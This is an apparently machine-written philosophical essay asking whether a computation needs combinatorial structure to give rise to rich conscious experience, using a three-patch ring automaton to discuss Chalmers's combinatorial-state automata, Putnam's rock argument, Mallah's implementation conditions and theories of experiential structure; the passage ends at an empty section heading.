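# Must a computation have combinatorial structure to give rise to conscious experience?

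## The question and the ideas it needs

Computationalism about experience holds that the computations a system carries out settle which conscious experiences, if any, it has. The system's material matters only where it affects the computations, so nerve cells and silicon chips could in principle support the same experiences. Many experiences seem to have parts that could vary separately. For example, someone who sees a red patch to the left of a green one could have seen the same red patch beside a blue one, or the same two colours the other way round. Computationalists therefore have to decide whether a computation that gives rise to such an experience needs combinatorial structure, that is, components of its own that can take different values and recombine.

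Two imaginary machines take in scenes of coloured patches and print identical descriptions of each scene. In the first, many components each respond to a small region of the scene and act on one another to produce the description. The second looks up the scene in a stored list that pairs every possible scene with a ready-made description, and prints the matching one. The list is like the giant table that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, but smaller. Could only the first machine have a rich visual experience?

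It is tempting to say yes, because too little seems to go on in the second machine to produce experience, whatever the machine is made of. In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989) gives no weight to the intuition that windmills and old beer cans are the wrong materials for a mind, since he finds it just as incomprehensible that impulses along neurons give rise to toothaches.

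In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) describes a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and a second machine that exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. Nobody could tell the two machines apart by their answers.

### Experience and what settles it

A phenomenal experience is a mental state that there is something it is like to be in, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. It probably feels like something to be a bat and probably does not feel like anything to be a stone, an example from *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Pains and tastes are the standard examples of phenomenal experiences, but Maudlin also counts the feel of pondering the fact that ice is made of water. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) separates such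 phenomenal properties from psychological ones, such as learning and belief, which he characterises by what they do within a system. A machine that names colours correctly does some of what perception does, but that leaves open whether there is something it is like to be that machine.

Experiences happen at particular times. In one of Maudlin's examples, Sam has a toothache at 12:05 and Sheila wonders about Fermat's last theorem for five minutes. A phenomenal episode is a stretch of experience, such as seeing three coloured patches for a second. Maudlin infers that whatever determines the character of an episode must be going on while the episode lasts. This seemingly harmless inference creates a problem for computationalists when a machine has parts that are idle during the episode.

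The technical name for "settling" is supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. The score of a football match supervenes on the list of goals, because two matches with the same list cannot have different scores. The list does not supervene on the score, since many different lists produce a score of 2–1. Computationalism is the view that experience supervenes on computation. On this view, two systems that carry out the same computations have the same experiences, though different computations might underlie the same experience.

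Other formulations are stronger or weaker in some respects. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, restates Hilary Putnam's 1967 definition. For an experience such as pain, there is at least one computation that every system capable of pain can carry out, and being capable of that computation is being capable of pain. Maudlin requires less uniformity across systems. His sufficiency condition says that for each type of conscious state there is some program, starting tape and sequence of machine steps such that any machine going through those steps will have that state while it does so. His necessity condition says only that a system in that state must be performing some nontrivial computation, which need not be the same in every system. Very different programs could therefore give rise to the same experience, possibly including some that have parts and others that do not.

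Chalmers's main argument that material doesn't matter to experience starts by supposing that it does. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same local job. Somewhere in the series there must then be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. He next imagines installing the silicon version of the differing circuit beside the neural one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the experience, say from bright red to bright blue, but the rest of the system would carry on as before and so have no way to notice. Chalmers finds this absurd, though a critic could reply that an unnoticeable change is merely strange.

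Either way, the argument covers only swaps that preserve the pattern of interaction among the parts. No series of such swaps would turn the machine with many components into the machine with the stored list, so a computationalist can accept the argument and still not know whether the machine with the stored list is conscious.

### Function, algorithm and machine

Much of the disagreement about stored lists comes from using the word "computation" for different things. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system, and Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to machine consciousness by them. At the top is the function computed: which output goes with which input. Below it comes the algorithm, the steps that lead from one to the other. At the bottom is the physical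 machine that goes through the steps. (Marr called the top level "computational", which is unfortunate here; "function" is clearer.)

Campero and colleagues illustrate the difference with sorting. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Merge sort divides the list, sorts the pieces and merges them. Both compute the same function, and either can run on different machines. Kleiner makes the same distinction mathematically, noting that we can know that a machine can compute a function without knowing which computation it uses.

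Campero and colleagues point out that "computationalism" is correspondingly ambiguous. On one version, which they associate with Alan Turing's proposal to judge intelligence by conversation, the function computed determines whether a system is conscious. The two patch-describing machines are then alike in experience, whatever their internal structure. On the other version, which they attribute to Chalmers among others, the algorithm matters too. Maudlin thinks a computational theory must take this second form to avoid behaviourism, the view that a mind consists in dispositions to behave.

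Even then, we must decide how finely to describe the algorithm. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, assume that experience supervenes on how a system is organised, and argue that the tractable question is which grain of description matters. They extend Marr's scheme to five levels, from outward behaviour through computation and internal causal structure to the whole organism and its interactions with its environment. The dispute over combinatorial structure mostly concerns the upper levels, between behaviour and causal structure.

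### Three patches in a ring

A finite-state automaton is the simplest kind of abstract machine with a memory. It has a fixed set of states and is in exactly one of them at a time. Its current state and input determine its next state, and many automata also produce an output at each step. For example, a coin switches a subway turnstile from locked to unlocked, and a push switches it back.

The example used from here on is only slightly more complicated. A machine has three patches arranged in a ring, each red or green, and it receives one bit at every step. If the bit is 0, the patches keep their colours. If it is 1, each colour moves one place round the ring, from patch 1 to patch 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1. The output is the display, meaning the colours of the three patches. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible displays, so a small table can describe the whole machine.

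| State | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | red | red | red | S1 | S1 |
| S2 | red | red | green | S2 | S3 |
| S3 | green | red | red | S3 | S4 |
| S4 | red | green | red | S4 | S2 |
| S5 | red | green | green | S5 | S6 |
| S6 | green | red | green | S6 | S7 |
| S7 | green | green | red | S7 | S5 |
| S8 | green | green | green | S8 | S8 |

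This machine is a toy example, and nobody claims that it is conscious. It stands in for whatever processing goes on when a person sees three patches, and it is small enough that a reader can check every claim about it by hand.

Different algorithms can compute the same displays. The obvious one stores three colours and copies each to its neighbour when a 1 arrives. Another leaves the stored colours in place and, when a 1 arrives, moves a pointer that marks where in the ring to start reading. A third could store the final display for every starting display and every input string up to some length, which takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 entries for ten-bit strings alone. All three compute the same function for inputs up to that length.

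### Maps that preserve structure

To compare such machines one needs a way to match the states of one with the states of another. A structure-preserving map is a translation that respects the transitions: moving one step and then translating leads to the same place as translating first and then moving one step. In symbols, if δ is the transition rule of the first machine, δ′ that of the second, and *h* the translation, then for every state *s* and input *i*

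*h*(δ(*s*, *i*)) = δ′(*h*(*s*), *i*).

A map that satisfies this condition is a homomorphism, and it may lose detail. For example, one such map sends each display to the number of red patches in it. Shifting the colours round never changes that number, so the map respects every transition, but it sends S2, S3 and S4 all to "two" and so loses the position of the green patch. The map from the pointer machine to the displays also loses detail. The machine has 24 states, one for each combination of 8 stored patterns and 3 pointer positions, and the map sends three of them to each of the 8 displays.

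An isomorphism is stricter. It pairs the states one to one, with none left over on either side, so the translation also works in reverse. Relabeling red as 1 and green as 0 gives an isomorphic machine.

If we remove the colour columns and keep only the labels S1 to S8 and their arrows, the pattern of transitions stays exactly the same. But the labels have no parts corresponding to the patches, and the arrows don't recover this structure. Swapping S1 and S8 leaves every arrow correct, even though the all-red display differs from S2 in one patch and the all-green display differs from it in two. An isomorphism preserves only the relations we choose to include in the comparison.

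In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) describe a related difficulty with their earlier proposal to merge any two states of a system that would lead to the same outputs under every possible series of later inputs. This merges the pointer machine's 24 states into 8 and makes the machine isomorphic to the original. But it also makes a complete lookup table isomorphic to a system whose activity feeds back into itself, as long as the two would respond alike. Kanai and Ma now consider the proposal incomplete for that reason, and they want the comparison to cover internal mechanisms as well, including what would happen if someone interfered with them.

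### From the abstract machine to the physical one

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system carries out. On Chalmers's account, it again depends on structure-preserving maps. Suppose an engineer builds the three-patch machine from three electronic cells, with a high voltage for red and a low one for green. Countless exact voltages count as "high", so the map from exact physical states to formal states is many to one. If we group the physical states that map to the same formal state into one type, the types match the formal states one to one. The device implements the automaton if being in a state of a given type and receiving a given input reliably causes it to enter a state of the type that the rule prescribes.

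A device follows the rule reliably only if it would have followed all sixteen entries, including those that a run of a few steps doesn't use. A film of the patches shows the right colours in the right order, but it would show the same colours if the bits had been different, so it doesn't implement the computation. Without this kind of condition, rocks and pails of water would count as performing all sorts of computations, as *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012) notes, perhaps even computations that suffice for a mind.

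The engineer decided that a high voltage means red, so one might still suspect that the computation depends on the observer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) responds by separating interpretation from implementation. People call a transistor's voltage "1" by convention, but the name does not make the gate switch.

They still allow one system to implement many computations at once, as Chalmers accepts. His desktop computer, for example, runs a text editor and a clock program. The engineer's device implements the three-patch machine, the four-state machine that only counts the reds, and the one with eight bare labels. A computationalist therefore has to say which computations experience depends on, because a single device can implement some that have parts and some that do not.

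### Three questions

Fleming and Shea (2024) report a long tradition of describing the structure of experience as a quality space, which orders experiences by how similar they are to one another. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a paper in the tradition of integrated information theory, describes a single experience as a whole made of distinctions and the relations that bind them, such as a hand, a book, and the hand's being on the book. It is not obvious that an ordering of many experiences is the same kind of structure as a set of parts within one experience.

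The states of a simple finite-state automaton are monadic, meaning that they have no internal components and differ only in their transitions. Chalmers thinks this makes such automata unsuitable for describing minds, so he replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, in which each total state is a list of component states.

Supervenience alone does not require the structure of an experience to match a structure in the computation. A law of nature could in principle assign an experience of three coloured patches to each of the labels S1 to S8, one by one. Systems in the same state would then always have the same experience, and computationalism would be true, even though nothing in any label corresponded to any patch. Someone who thinks no such law could hold needs a further premise about how experience and computation are related.

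## What it means for an experience to have parts

People who say that experience has structure can mean different things. They may mean that an experience is made up of parts, or that it has features that can vary separately and recombine, like the colours of neighbouring patches. Or they may mean only that experiences resemble one another to different degrees, as orange looks more like red than like blue. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, call it uncontroversial that experiences have structure, but find little consensus on how to think about it systematically. They list quality spaces as a separate topic from parts and wholes.

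The difference matters to a computationalist because components that recombine in a computation are an obvious counterpart to features that recombine in an experience, but a much less obvious counterpart to an ordering by similarity.

### Parts, recombination and similarity

Suppose someone looks at the three patches for a second and sees red, red and green. If the experience has parts, it contains a smaller experience of each patch. If it allows recombination, any one patch could have looked different while the other two looked the same. If it has a place in a quality space, it is more like some of the seven alternatives than others.

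An experience could have parts without allowing them to be recombined. Imagine a creature that sees three patches, each either red or green, but whose visual system makes all three look the same colour. Its experience might still contain three smaller experiences, but no patch could change colour alone, because the creature can only see all red or all green.

An experience could also conceivably allow recombination without having parts. Perhaps the viewer has one undivided experience that presents a colour at each of three places. The colour at each place could have been different, even though the experience contains no smaller experience of that place.

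Experiences can be ordered by similarity without having parts that recombine. Suppose that instead of the eight displays, we had eight intensities of a single ache, from barely noticeable to severe. The fourth ache is more like the fifth than like the eighth, so the aches have an order, but only one feature varies and no ache contains a milder one as a part. Recombination also doesn't determine which experiences are similar. Red-green-red and green-red-green differ in every patch, yet a viewer might find the two displays alike because patch 2 is the odd one out in both.

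We can't infer the structure of experiences from how many are possible. There are eight displays and eight aches, and we could label either set with the three-bit strings from 000 to 111. Each bit in a display's label stands for a patch, but the bits in an ache's label don't stand for parts of the ache.

### The case for parts

At a given moment someone may see a red book and a green tree, hear birds and have a sore shoulder. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, regard these as distinct experiences, because the person could have seen the book without hearing the birds, or vice versa. But there is also something it is like to have the experiences together. Bayne and Chalmers call such experiences "phenomenally unified" and say that a single encompassing experience subsumes them. If one experience subsumes all the others, it is the person's total phenomenal state,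 or what it is like to be that person at that time.

Bayne and Chalmers argue that this claim is not trivial. Anyone who sees a book and feels a pain is in the combined state of doing both, but there need not be anything it is like to be in that combined state. The philosopher Susan Hurley, for instance, discussed the possibility that two experiences are each unified with a third but not with each other. Someone in whom this happened would have all three experiences without experiencing all three together. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that such a case is impossible, but they don't claim to have proved it.

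Having experiences together differs from being able to report them together. In a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, people saw three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. If a tone then indicated which row to report, they got an average of 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row it was. When they had to report all twelve letters, they averaged only 4.5. Bayne and Chalmers think it natural to conclude that people have access to any one row but not to all the rows at once, although they concede that reporting might destroy the access. They find it somewhat more plausible that people experience all the letters than that they experience none in detail. If so, an experience can have more elements than the person having it can report.

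According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), subsumption need not be a relation of whole to part, but Tim Bayne later interpreted it that way. On his account, experiences are unified when they are parts of one total experience. Barry Dainton instead starts with the component experiences and a basic relation between them, which he calls co-consciousness. The field of experience consists of components that stand in this relation.

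According to *Combining Minds* (Roelofs, 2015), a common view is that the parts of an experience are nested. A total experience contains a visual experience, which contains experiences of colours and shapes. People who hold this view don't suppose that there is a separate subject who has only the visual experience.

### The case for a single experience

William James thought that experiences could not combine in this way. In his best-known example, twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James concluded that when someone does think of a whole, that thought replaces the simpler ones and does not contain them. For example, he held that someone who thinks of the whole alphabet has a new thought, which isn't just the thoughts of the separate letters added together.

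The twelve men are separate subjects, however, whereas one person sees all three patches, so defenders of parts can say that the whole experience and its parts all belong to that person. James might still insist that even one person's experiences cannot combine and remain distinct, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, his example gives no independent reason to think so.

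Michael Tye argues that a person has only one experience at a time, with a complex content. Suppose instead that a person's experiences are unified parts of a whole. Their unity makes a difference to what the whole is like, so Tye argues that the unity must itself be an experience. Something would then have to unify this experience with the others, and that would be yet another experience, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Consciousness* list John Searle as another advocate of Tye's view. Searle denies that a unified conscious field contains a separate visual consciousness.

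The most promising reply to Tye is that unity is a way of having experiences. Three notes played smoothly sound different from three detached notes, but the smoothness isn't a fourth note. I see no obvious reason to count unity as a further experience either, and Tye's regress starts only if we do.

Part of this dispute is about how to count experiences. The viewer of the patches has several if we count by subject, time and what the experiences are like, but only one if we count by subject and time alone. Those who count only one still need to talk about its visual and auditory sides, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "experience-slices", and they can then ask what unifies the slices.

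The colors presented at different patches can be recombined whether we count one experience or several. On Tye's view, the viewer has a single experience that presents red at patch 1, red at patch 2 and green at patch 3. She could have had a single experience that differed only in presenting green at patch 2. All eight combinations of red and green are still possible, and each differs from three others at exactly one patch.

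### When the whole changes the parts

Holism is a bigger problem for recombination than Tye's view is. In *The Microstructure of Experience*, Lee uses the term for the view that total experiences are more fundamental than their parts, whereas atomists hold that the parts are more fundamental. Rudolf Carnap, for instance, chose "total experiences" over atoms of experience as the elements of his philosophical system, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Such a holist can still accept that experiences have parts. A more radical holist claims that no part would be the same outside its whole.

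Bayne and Chalmers consider a version of this claim as an objection. A red book might look different beside a moving car than it does alone, and then the larger experience of both would not subsume the original experience of the book. They reply that the larger experience subsumes the experience of the book as it looks beside the car. This reply defends their thesis about unity, which concerns a single moment, but not recombination, which requires the same part to recur in different wholes.

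Suppose the exact shade of each of the three patches depends on the colours of the other two, much as a grey square looks darker on a white page than on a black one. Patch 1 then has four shades of red and four of green, one of each for every combination of colours at patches 2 and 3. Its exact shade is different in each of the eight displays, and the same is true of the other two patches. So no patch can change while the others stay exactly the same.

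But patch 1 still looks reddish in four of the displays and greenish in the other four. These coarser features recur, and they vary separately from the coarse colours of patches 2 and 3. A holist may object that "reddish at patch 1" is only an abstraction from the whole. Lee mentions a similar view of colour, on which hue, saturation and brightness are abstractions from a colour, not ingredients of it. But the abstraction still describes a real respect in which four of the displays are alike. To eliminate recombination altogether, a holist would have to deny that patch 1 looks at all similar in those four displays, which is hard to believe.

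### Structure that introspection cannot find

The parts and features discussed so far are ones that a viewer could notice. In a passage that Lee quotes, Dainton denies that an experience can also have structure that its owner cannot discover by attending to it. Physical objects have constituents that nobody can see, but Dainton holds that a phenomenal object has only the parts that are manifest in the experience, because the study of experience is restricted to appearances.

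Lee defends the possibility of microphenomenal structure, in which properties of experience that we cannot introspect make up the ones we can. He compares an experience to an image made of stacked photographic layers. Someone looking at the image may not be able to tell the layers apart, but removing one would change how the image looks. Likewise, a hidden component of an experience would contribute to what the experience is like, even though the person having it could not pick it out.

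Lee thinks the main argument against the idea that experiences have microscopic components rests on the principle that anyone who introspects an experience is in a position to know which experiences make it up. We don't find microscopic components when we introspect, so if the principle is true, there are none. Lee rejects the principle, citing three cases.

People with pain asymbolia, which results from brain damage, report feeling the same pain sensations as before but without the unpleasantness. The standard explanation is that ordinary pain has a sensory component and an affective one, although most people who introspect a pain take it to be simple. Similarly, much of the taste of a ripe mango comes from smell, as anyone who pinches their nose while eating one will find, yet the taste can seem to be one simple quality. Someone who stares at the centre of a dense mosaic of coloured pixels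 also cannot tell exactly which local experiences make up their experience of the whole.

The mosaic seems to me the weakest of these cases, since even a casual viewer knows that the experience has many local parts and only fails to identify them. Flavour is a stronger case because the experience can seem to have no parts at all. Lee acknowledges that the standard account of asymbolia has critics, but points out that they would also need to show that introspection alone could have revealed it to be false. One could also object that smell and taste are only aspects of a flavour, not components of it. Lee replies that his thesis is neutral about whether the whole or the components are more fundamental.

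These cases show that an experience can seem simpler than it is, but they do not show that microphenomenal structure exists. Lee places his examples on the borderline between what we can and cannot introspect, and he thinks we lack the tools to test the general hypothesis. An argument from the structure of experience should therefore not rely on hidden components, but an opponent cannot prove that an experience is simple by saying that it feels simple.

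### Structure in the description and structure in the experience

We can describe eight aches with three bits each, so a structure must do more than provide a workable description of experience to belong to it. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, propose a definition of what more is required. A mathematical structure consists of one or more sets, called domains, with relations or functions on them, and it usually has to satisfy axioms. In an ordering of colours, the domain is a set of colours, the relation might be "darker than", and one axiom is that no colour is darker than itself.

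According to Kleiner and Ludwig, earlier proposals relied, directly or indirectly, on two conditions. The elements of the domains must correspond to aspects of experience, which is their neutral word for qualities or phenomenal properties, and the axioms must hold. These conditions are too easy to satisfy. For any set of aspects, counting every subset as a region satisfies the axioms of topology, the mathematics of connectedness and nearness. Splitting the same set arbitrarily in two and counting only the two pieces, the whole set and the empty set as regions also satisfies them. The two structures are incompatible, yet both meet the conditions, and we can show this without examining any experience.

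Kleiner and Ludwig therefore add a condition about variations. A variation takes one experience *e* to another experience *e*′ and specifies which aspect goes where. If *A*(*e*) is the set of aspects of *e*, the variation is a map

*v* : *A*(*e*) → *A*(*e*′).

The map can leave some aspects out, because aspects may disappear and new ones may appear in *e*′. If a relation *R* holds between the aspects *b*₁, …, *b*ₘ, a variation preserves *R* when *R* also holds between *v*(*b*₁), …, *v*(*b*ₘ). A structure is a structure of experience if its domains consist of aspects and if, for each of its relations or functions, there is an aspect that changes in exactly those variations that fail to preserve that relation or function.

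Their main example also has three coloured patches, or rather three colour chips, one of which serves as a fixed reference. Suppose that the left chip looks less similar to the reference than the right one does. The relation is "less similar to the reference than", and its counterpart is the viewer's experience of that difference in similarity. If someone swaps the colours of the left and right chips, the relation no longer holds between the colours in their new places, and the experience of the difference changes with it. If someone replaces both colours with new ones that keep the order, both the relation and the experience remain. The ordering therefore belongs to the experience. (It also has to be transitive to count as an ordering, which Kleiner and Ludwig assume for the example but regard as an empirical question.)

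The definition explains what is wrong with the three-bit aches. Suppose the aches are numbered 000 to 111 from mildest to most severe, and someone feels two of them at once, one in each hand. The third and fourth aches (010 and 011) have the same first bit, but the fourth and fifth (011 and 100) don't, so changing from the first pair to the second breaks the relation "has the same first bit as". But nothing in the experience changes in all and only the cases where this relation breaks. Both hands hurt slightly more, as they also would in many changes that preserve the relation. "Hurts more than" does have a counterpart in the experience, because one can feel that one hand hurts more than the other.

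The patches pass the test more easily. In red-red-green, patches 1 and 2 are the same colour, and the viewer sees that they match. Any variation that makes their colours differ also changes that aspect of the experience.

Kleiner and Ludwig also apply their definition to unity and encounter a regress like Tye's. If every set of aspects had a further aspect of being unified, that aspect would form a new set with the old ones, and the new set would need its own aspect of being unified. They avoid this by restricting the claim to sets of aspects that a person experiences as unified. They suggest that these sets include the regions of the visual field, and that the visual field has a topology because overlaps and unions of regions seem to be regions too.

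Their definition requires only that each experience have a definite set of aspects, so Bayne and Tye could both use it. It gives us a way to reject components that exist only in someone's notation. It doesn't settle whether aspects are parts, and it can't be used to determine which experiences are possible because it takes the range of possible experiences as given.

### Experiences that seem simple

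Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, distinguishes simple phenomenal characters from complex ones, which have other phenomenal characters as parts. What it is like to see a red square may have reddish and squarish parts, while what it is like to see red may be simple. She adds that a simple character can still have a hue, saturation and brightness, and so a place in a quality space.

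When an ordinary viewer sees nothing but an even expanse of red, the experience still has parts, even though no edges or contrasts separate them. The left half could have been green while the right half stayed red. The all-red display is a smaller example. Its three patches match, but any of them could have been green, and it is only one of eight possible displays. A uniform field would be a simple experience only for a creature that could never see anything except uniform fields.

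A pure tone has no left and right halves, but it has a pitch and a loudness, and the same pitch can be loud or soft. If we count these as features, the tone allows a modest amount of recombination without having parts. A listener can hear a tone get louder while its pitch stays the same, so pitch and loudness seem to have a better claim to be real features than the bits of the aches do, though one could reply that they are merely two coordinates we use to locate a simple quality. Even if they are real, a theory of consciousness has much less structure to explain in a two-feature experience than in a visual scene.

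Contentless awareness is the hardest case. Some meditators report periods in which they are aware but have no thoughts, sensations or sense of space. These reports could be mistaken, because someone recalling such a period might have missed or forgotten faint bodily feelings, just as a flavour can seem simple when it isn't. But if some of the reports are accurate, some experiences vary only in whether they occur. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, observes that most current theories of consciousness address yes-or-no questions of this sort, such as whether someone consciously perceives a stimulus. An experience with no features that vary gives us no reason to look for components in the underlying computation, so a claim that all experience requires combinatorial structure would need some other support.

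### What "rich" has to mean

The argument about computation should therefore concern rich experiences, where an experience is rich if it has several features at once, each of which could have been different while the others stayed the same. The more such features it has, the richer it is. Richness in this sense doesn't depend on vividness, since a severe ache can be more vivid than an experience of three patches. Nor does it depend on how much someone can report, if Bayne and Chalmers are right about Sperling's letters.

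More exactly, an experience is rich if it has features *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, with *n* at least 2, such that for each *f*ᵢ there is another possible experience that differs from it in *f*ᵢ and agrees with it in the rest. The features may be coarse, like being reddish at patch 1, but each must make a real difference to what the experience is like. Red-red-green qualifies with *n* = 3, because the viewer could also have seen green-red-green, red-green-green or red-red-red. Not every combination has to be possible. Red-red-green would still be rich if human vision ruled out seeing green-green-green.

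The weakest premise about experience that is strong enough for the argument is that at least some experiences are rich in this sense. Tye can accept it because it doesn't divide an experience into smaller ones. Most holists can accept it too, because it doesn't require exact shades to recur and it allows the whole to be more fundamental than its features. It also requires no hidden structure. A premise about similarity alone would be weaker but insufficient, because eight labels without components could be placed in a row that matches the order of the eight aches.

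## What structure a computation can have

We can describe the three-patch machine by its colours or by the bare labels S1 to S8. The choice began to matter to philosophers because machines with bare labels turned out to be very easy to implement.

### Putnam's rock

In 1988 Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton", as Giunti quotes him in *What is a physical realization* (2017). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. If a rock carries out every computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind, then the rock has a mind.

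The proof concerns automata without inputs, so we will assume that the three-patch machine receives only 1s. Starting from red-red-green, it goes through S2, S3, S4, S2, S3, S4 and S2. Putnam argues that a rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings affects it as a clock would. For the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, we can therefore define S2 as any state the rock is in during the first, fourth or seventh minute, S3 as any state from the second or fifth, and S4 as any state from the third or sixth. Under these definitions, the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the machine.

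Chalmers objects that the rock, like the film of the patches, wouldn't reliably follow the whole rule. A gust of wind at 12:03 might have put it in a state with no label, and nothing in it corresponds to S1, S5, S6, S7 or S8. The definitions are also contrived, but he doesn't object to that, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out.

Chalmers then shows that two small additions repair the proof: a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever someone puts it. When the three-patch machine receives only 1s, it has four separate tracks. S1 and S8 each repeat forever, S2 to S4 form a loop, and S5 to S7 form another. A dial with four settings can pick the track while the clock counts the steps along it. Each of the eight states then corresponds to some combinations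 of clock and dial, and the system would continue correctly from any of them. So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

Inputs make the trick harder, because S2 must lead to S2 after a 0 but to S3 after a 1, and a clock advances the same way after either. Suppose, though, that a device keeps a record of every bit it receives. If its dial is set to S2 and the record is 1, 0, 1, we can count the device as being in S4, because the machine would be in S4 if it had started in S2 and received those bits. After another 1, we count it as being in S2. Any device with a dial, a record and the right displays therefore implements the eight-state machine, even if the record plays no part in producing the displays.

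By the same reasoning, the machine that only outputs zero implements the one that checks for primes first, as long as it has a dial and a record. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no easy way to avoid it for automata of this kind. This result would make computationalism hard to distinguish from behaviourism, because two people who behaved alike would have to be mentally alike, provided each carried a dial and a video camera.

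He also gives an argument that does not rely on dials or records. Any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement the same simpler automaton, which also has that behaviour. If a system's mind depends only on the simplest automaton sufficient for its behaviour, then any two systems that behave alike have the same mind. We can avoid this conclusion only by accepting that the extra structure matters or by no longer using such automata to describe minds.

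### States with components

Chalmers blames the monadic states, because a bare label puts almost no limit on which physical states we may lump together under it. The total state of a combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, is instead a list:

*s* = [*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ].

Each component has a finite number of possible values. Inputs and outputs can be lists as well, say [*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ] and [*o*₁, …, *o*ₗ]. Each component has its own rule, which gives its next value from the old state and the input, and so does each element of the output:

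*s*ⱼ′ = *f*ⱼ(*s*, *x*) and *o*ₘ = *g*ₘ(*s*, *x*).

A rule may use the whole list, but often it uses only a few components. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the colours of the three patches, the three-patch machine needs only these rules:

- *p*₁′ = *p*₁ if the bit is 0, and *p*₃ if it is 1
- *p*₂′ = *p*₂ if the bit is 0, and *p*₁ if it is 1
- *p*₃′ = *p*₃ if the bit is 0, and *p*₂ if it is 1

These three rules replace the sixteen transitions of the monadic table. With twenty patches, the CSA has 20 rules, while the monadic machine has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states and so 2,097,152 transitions.

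We can turn any finite CSA into a monadic machine by giving each possible list its own label. The two produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and Chalmers accepts that neither can compute anything the other cannot. They differ in what a physical system must be like to implement them. To implement the CSA, we must be able to divide the system into parts, one for each component, and map the states of each part to the values of its component. Whenever the parts' states map to a given list and the system receives a given input, this must reliably cause the parts to enter states that map to the next list and the system to produce the right output.

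This condition is hard to meet when there are many components. If a system has 1,000 components with ten possible values each, it must satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ constraints, one for each possible list of values. Chalmers estimates that an arbitrary set of states has less than a one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of satisfying them all.

### Why the components need separate parts

None of this would help if we could define the parts however we liked. A device could have a single dial with eight positions, S1 to S8, and a mechanism that turns it according to the table. We could define "patch 1 is red" to mean that the dial is at S1, S2, S4 or S5, "patch 2 is red" to mean that it is at S1, S2, S3 or S6, and "patch 3 is red" to mean that it is at S1, S3, S4 or S7. All three component rules would then hold, although the device has only one moving part. Chalmers shows that the same construction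 works for any CSA, so implementing one would be no harder than implementing the corresponding monadic machine. To prevent this, he requires each component to correspond to a distinct physical region, a requirement that the engineer's three electronic cells meet and the dial does not.

Chalmers worries that this condition may be too strict. In computers with virtual memory, for example, the value of one component can be stored in different places at different times. The pointer version of the three-patch machine has the same problem, since no single cell always holds the colour of patch 1. Chalmers suggests treating such cases in two stages, where the device implements a larger CSA, here with three cells and a pointer as its components, and the larger CSA has a suitable mathematical relation to the smaller one. But not every structure-preserving map can count as suitable, because there is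 also one from the dial's eight positions to the eight displays. Chalmers leaves open exactly what the relation should be.

The condition may also be too loose. Putnam's trick fails if each of three cells keeps only its own record of the inputs, because after an input of 1, patch 2 must take patch 1's old colour, which cell 2 has not recorded. But the trick works if every cell copies the complete records of all three cells at every step, because each cell then contains enough information for us to assign it whatever value the CSA requires. Chalmers replies that the records would triple in size at each step and so grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps, which no realistic system could manage. He still thinks such a system should not count, and suggests that each formal transition might need a uniform causal mechanism behind it.

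Mallah argues in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that this loophole can arise in something as ordinary as a weighing scale. Suppose each weight in a set is twice as heavy as the last, and each sits in a different place on the scale. The needle's position reveals exactly which weights are present, so we can read the weights as a binary number and label each position "prime" or "not prime" accordingly. The scale then tests numbers for primality in a single step, and the components occupy separate regions. But we did all the primality testing ourselves when we labeled the needle's positions.

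Mallah replaces the requirement of separate regions with two conditions about information. First, the physical state that underlies a component must not reveal more about the earlier values of the components that determined it than the component's own value does. Second, that state must not reveal the present values of the other components. The scale fails the first condition because the needle's position reveals every weight, while the component's value, "prime", does not. The eight-position dial fails the second because its position reveals all three colours.

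Mallah also thinks a general definition of computation shouldn't mention space. He would let two components share all their physical parts if they depended on different aspects of how those parts are arranged. For example, if exactly one light is on in a grid, that light's row and column count as separate components, even though both depend on all the lights.

These conditions seem closer to what we want than requiring separate regions, since they explain why the scale is a fraud. But we need a further rule for the pointer machine, where the cells and pointer that determine patch 1's colour also reveal the other two colours.

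### Factoring a machine with bare labels

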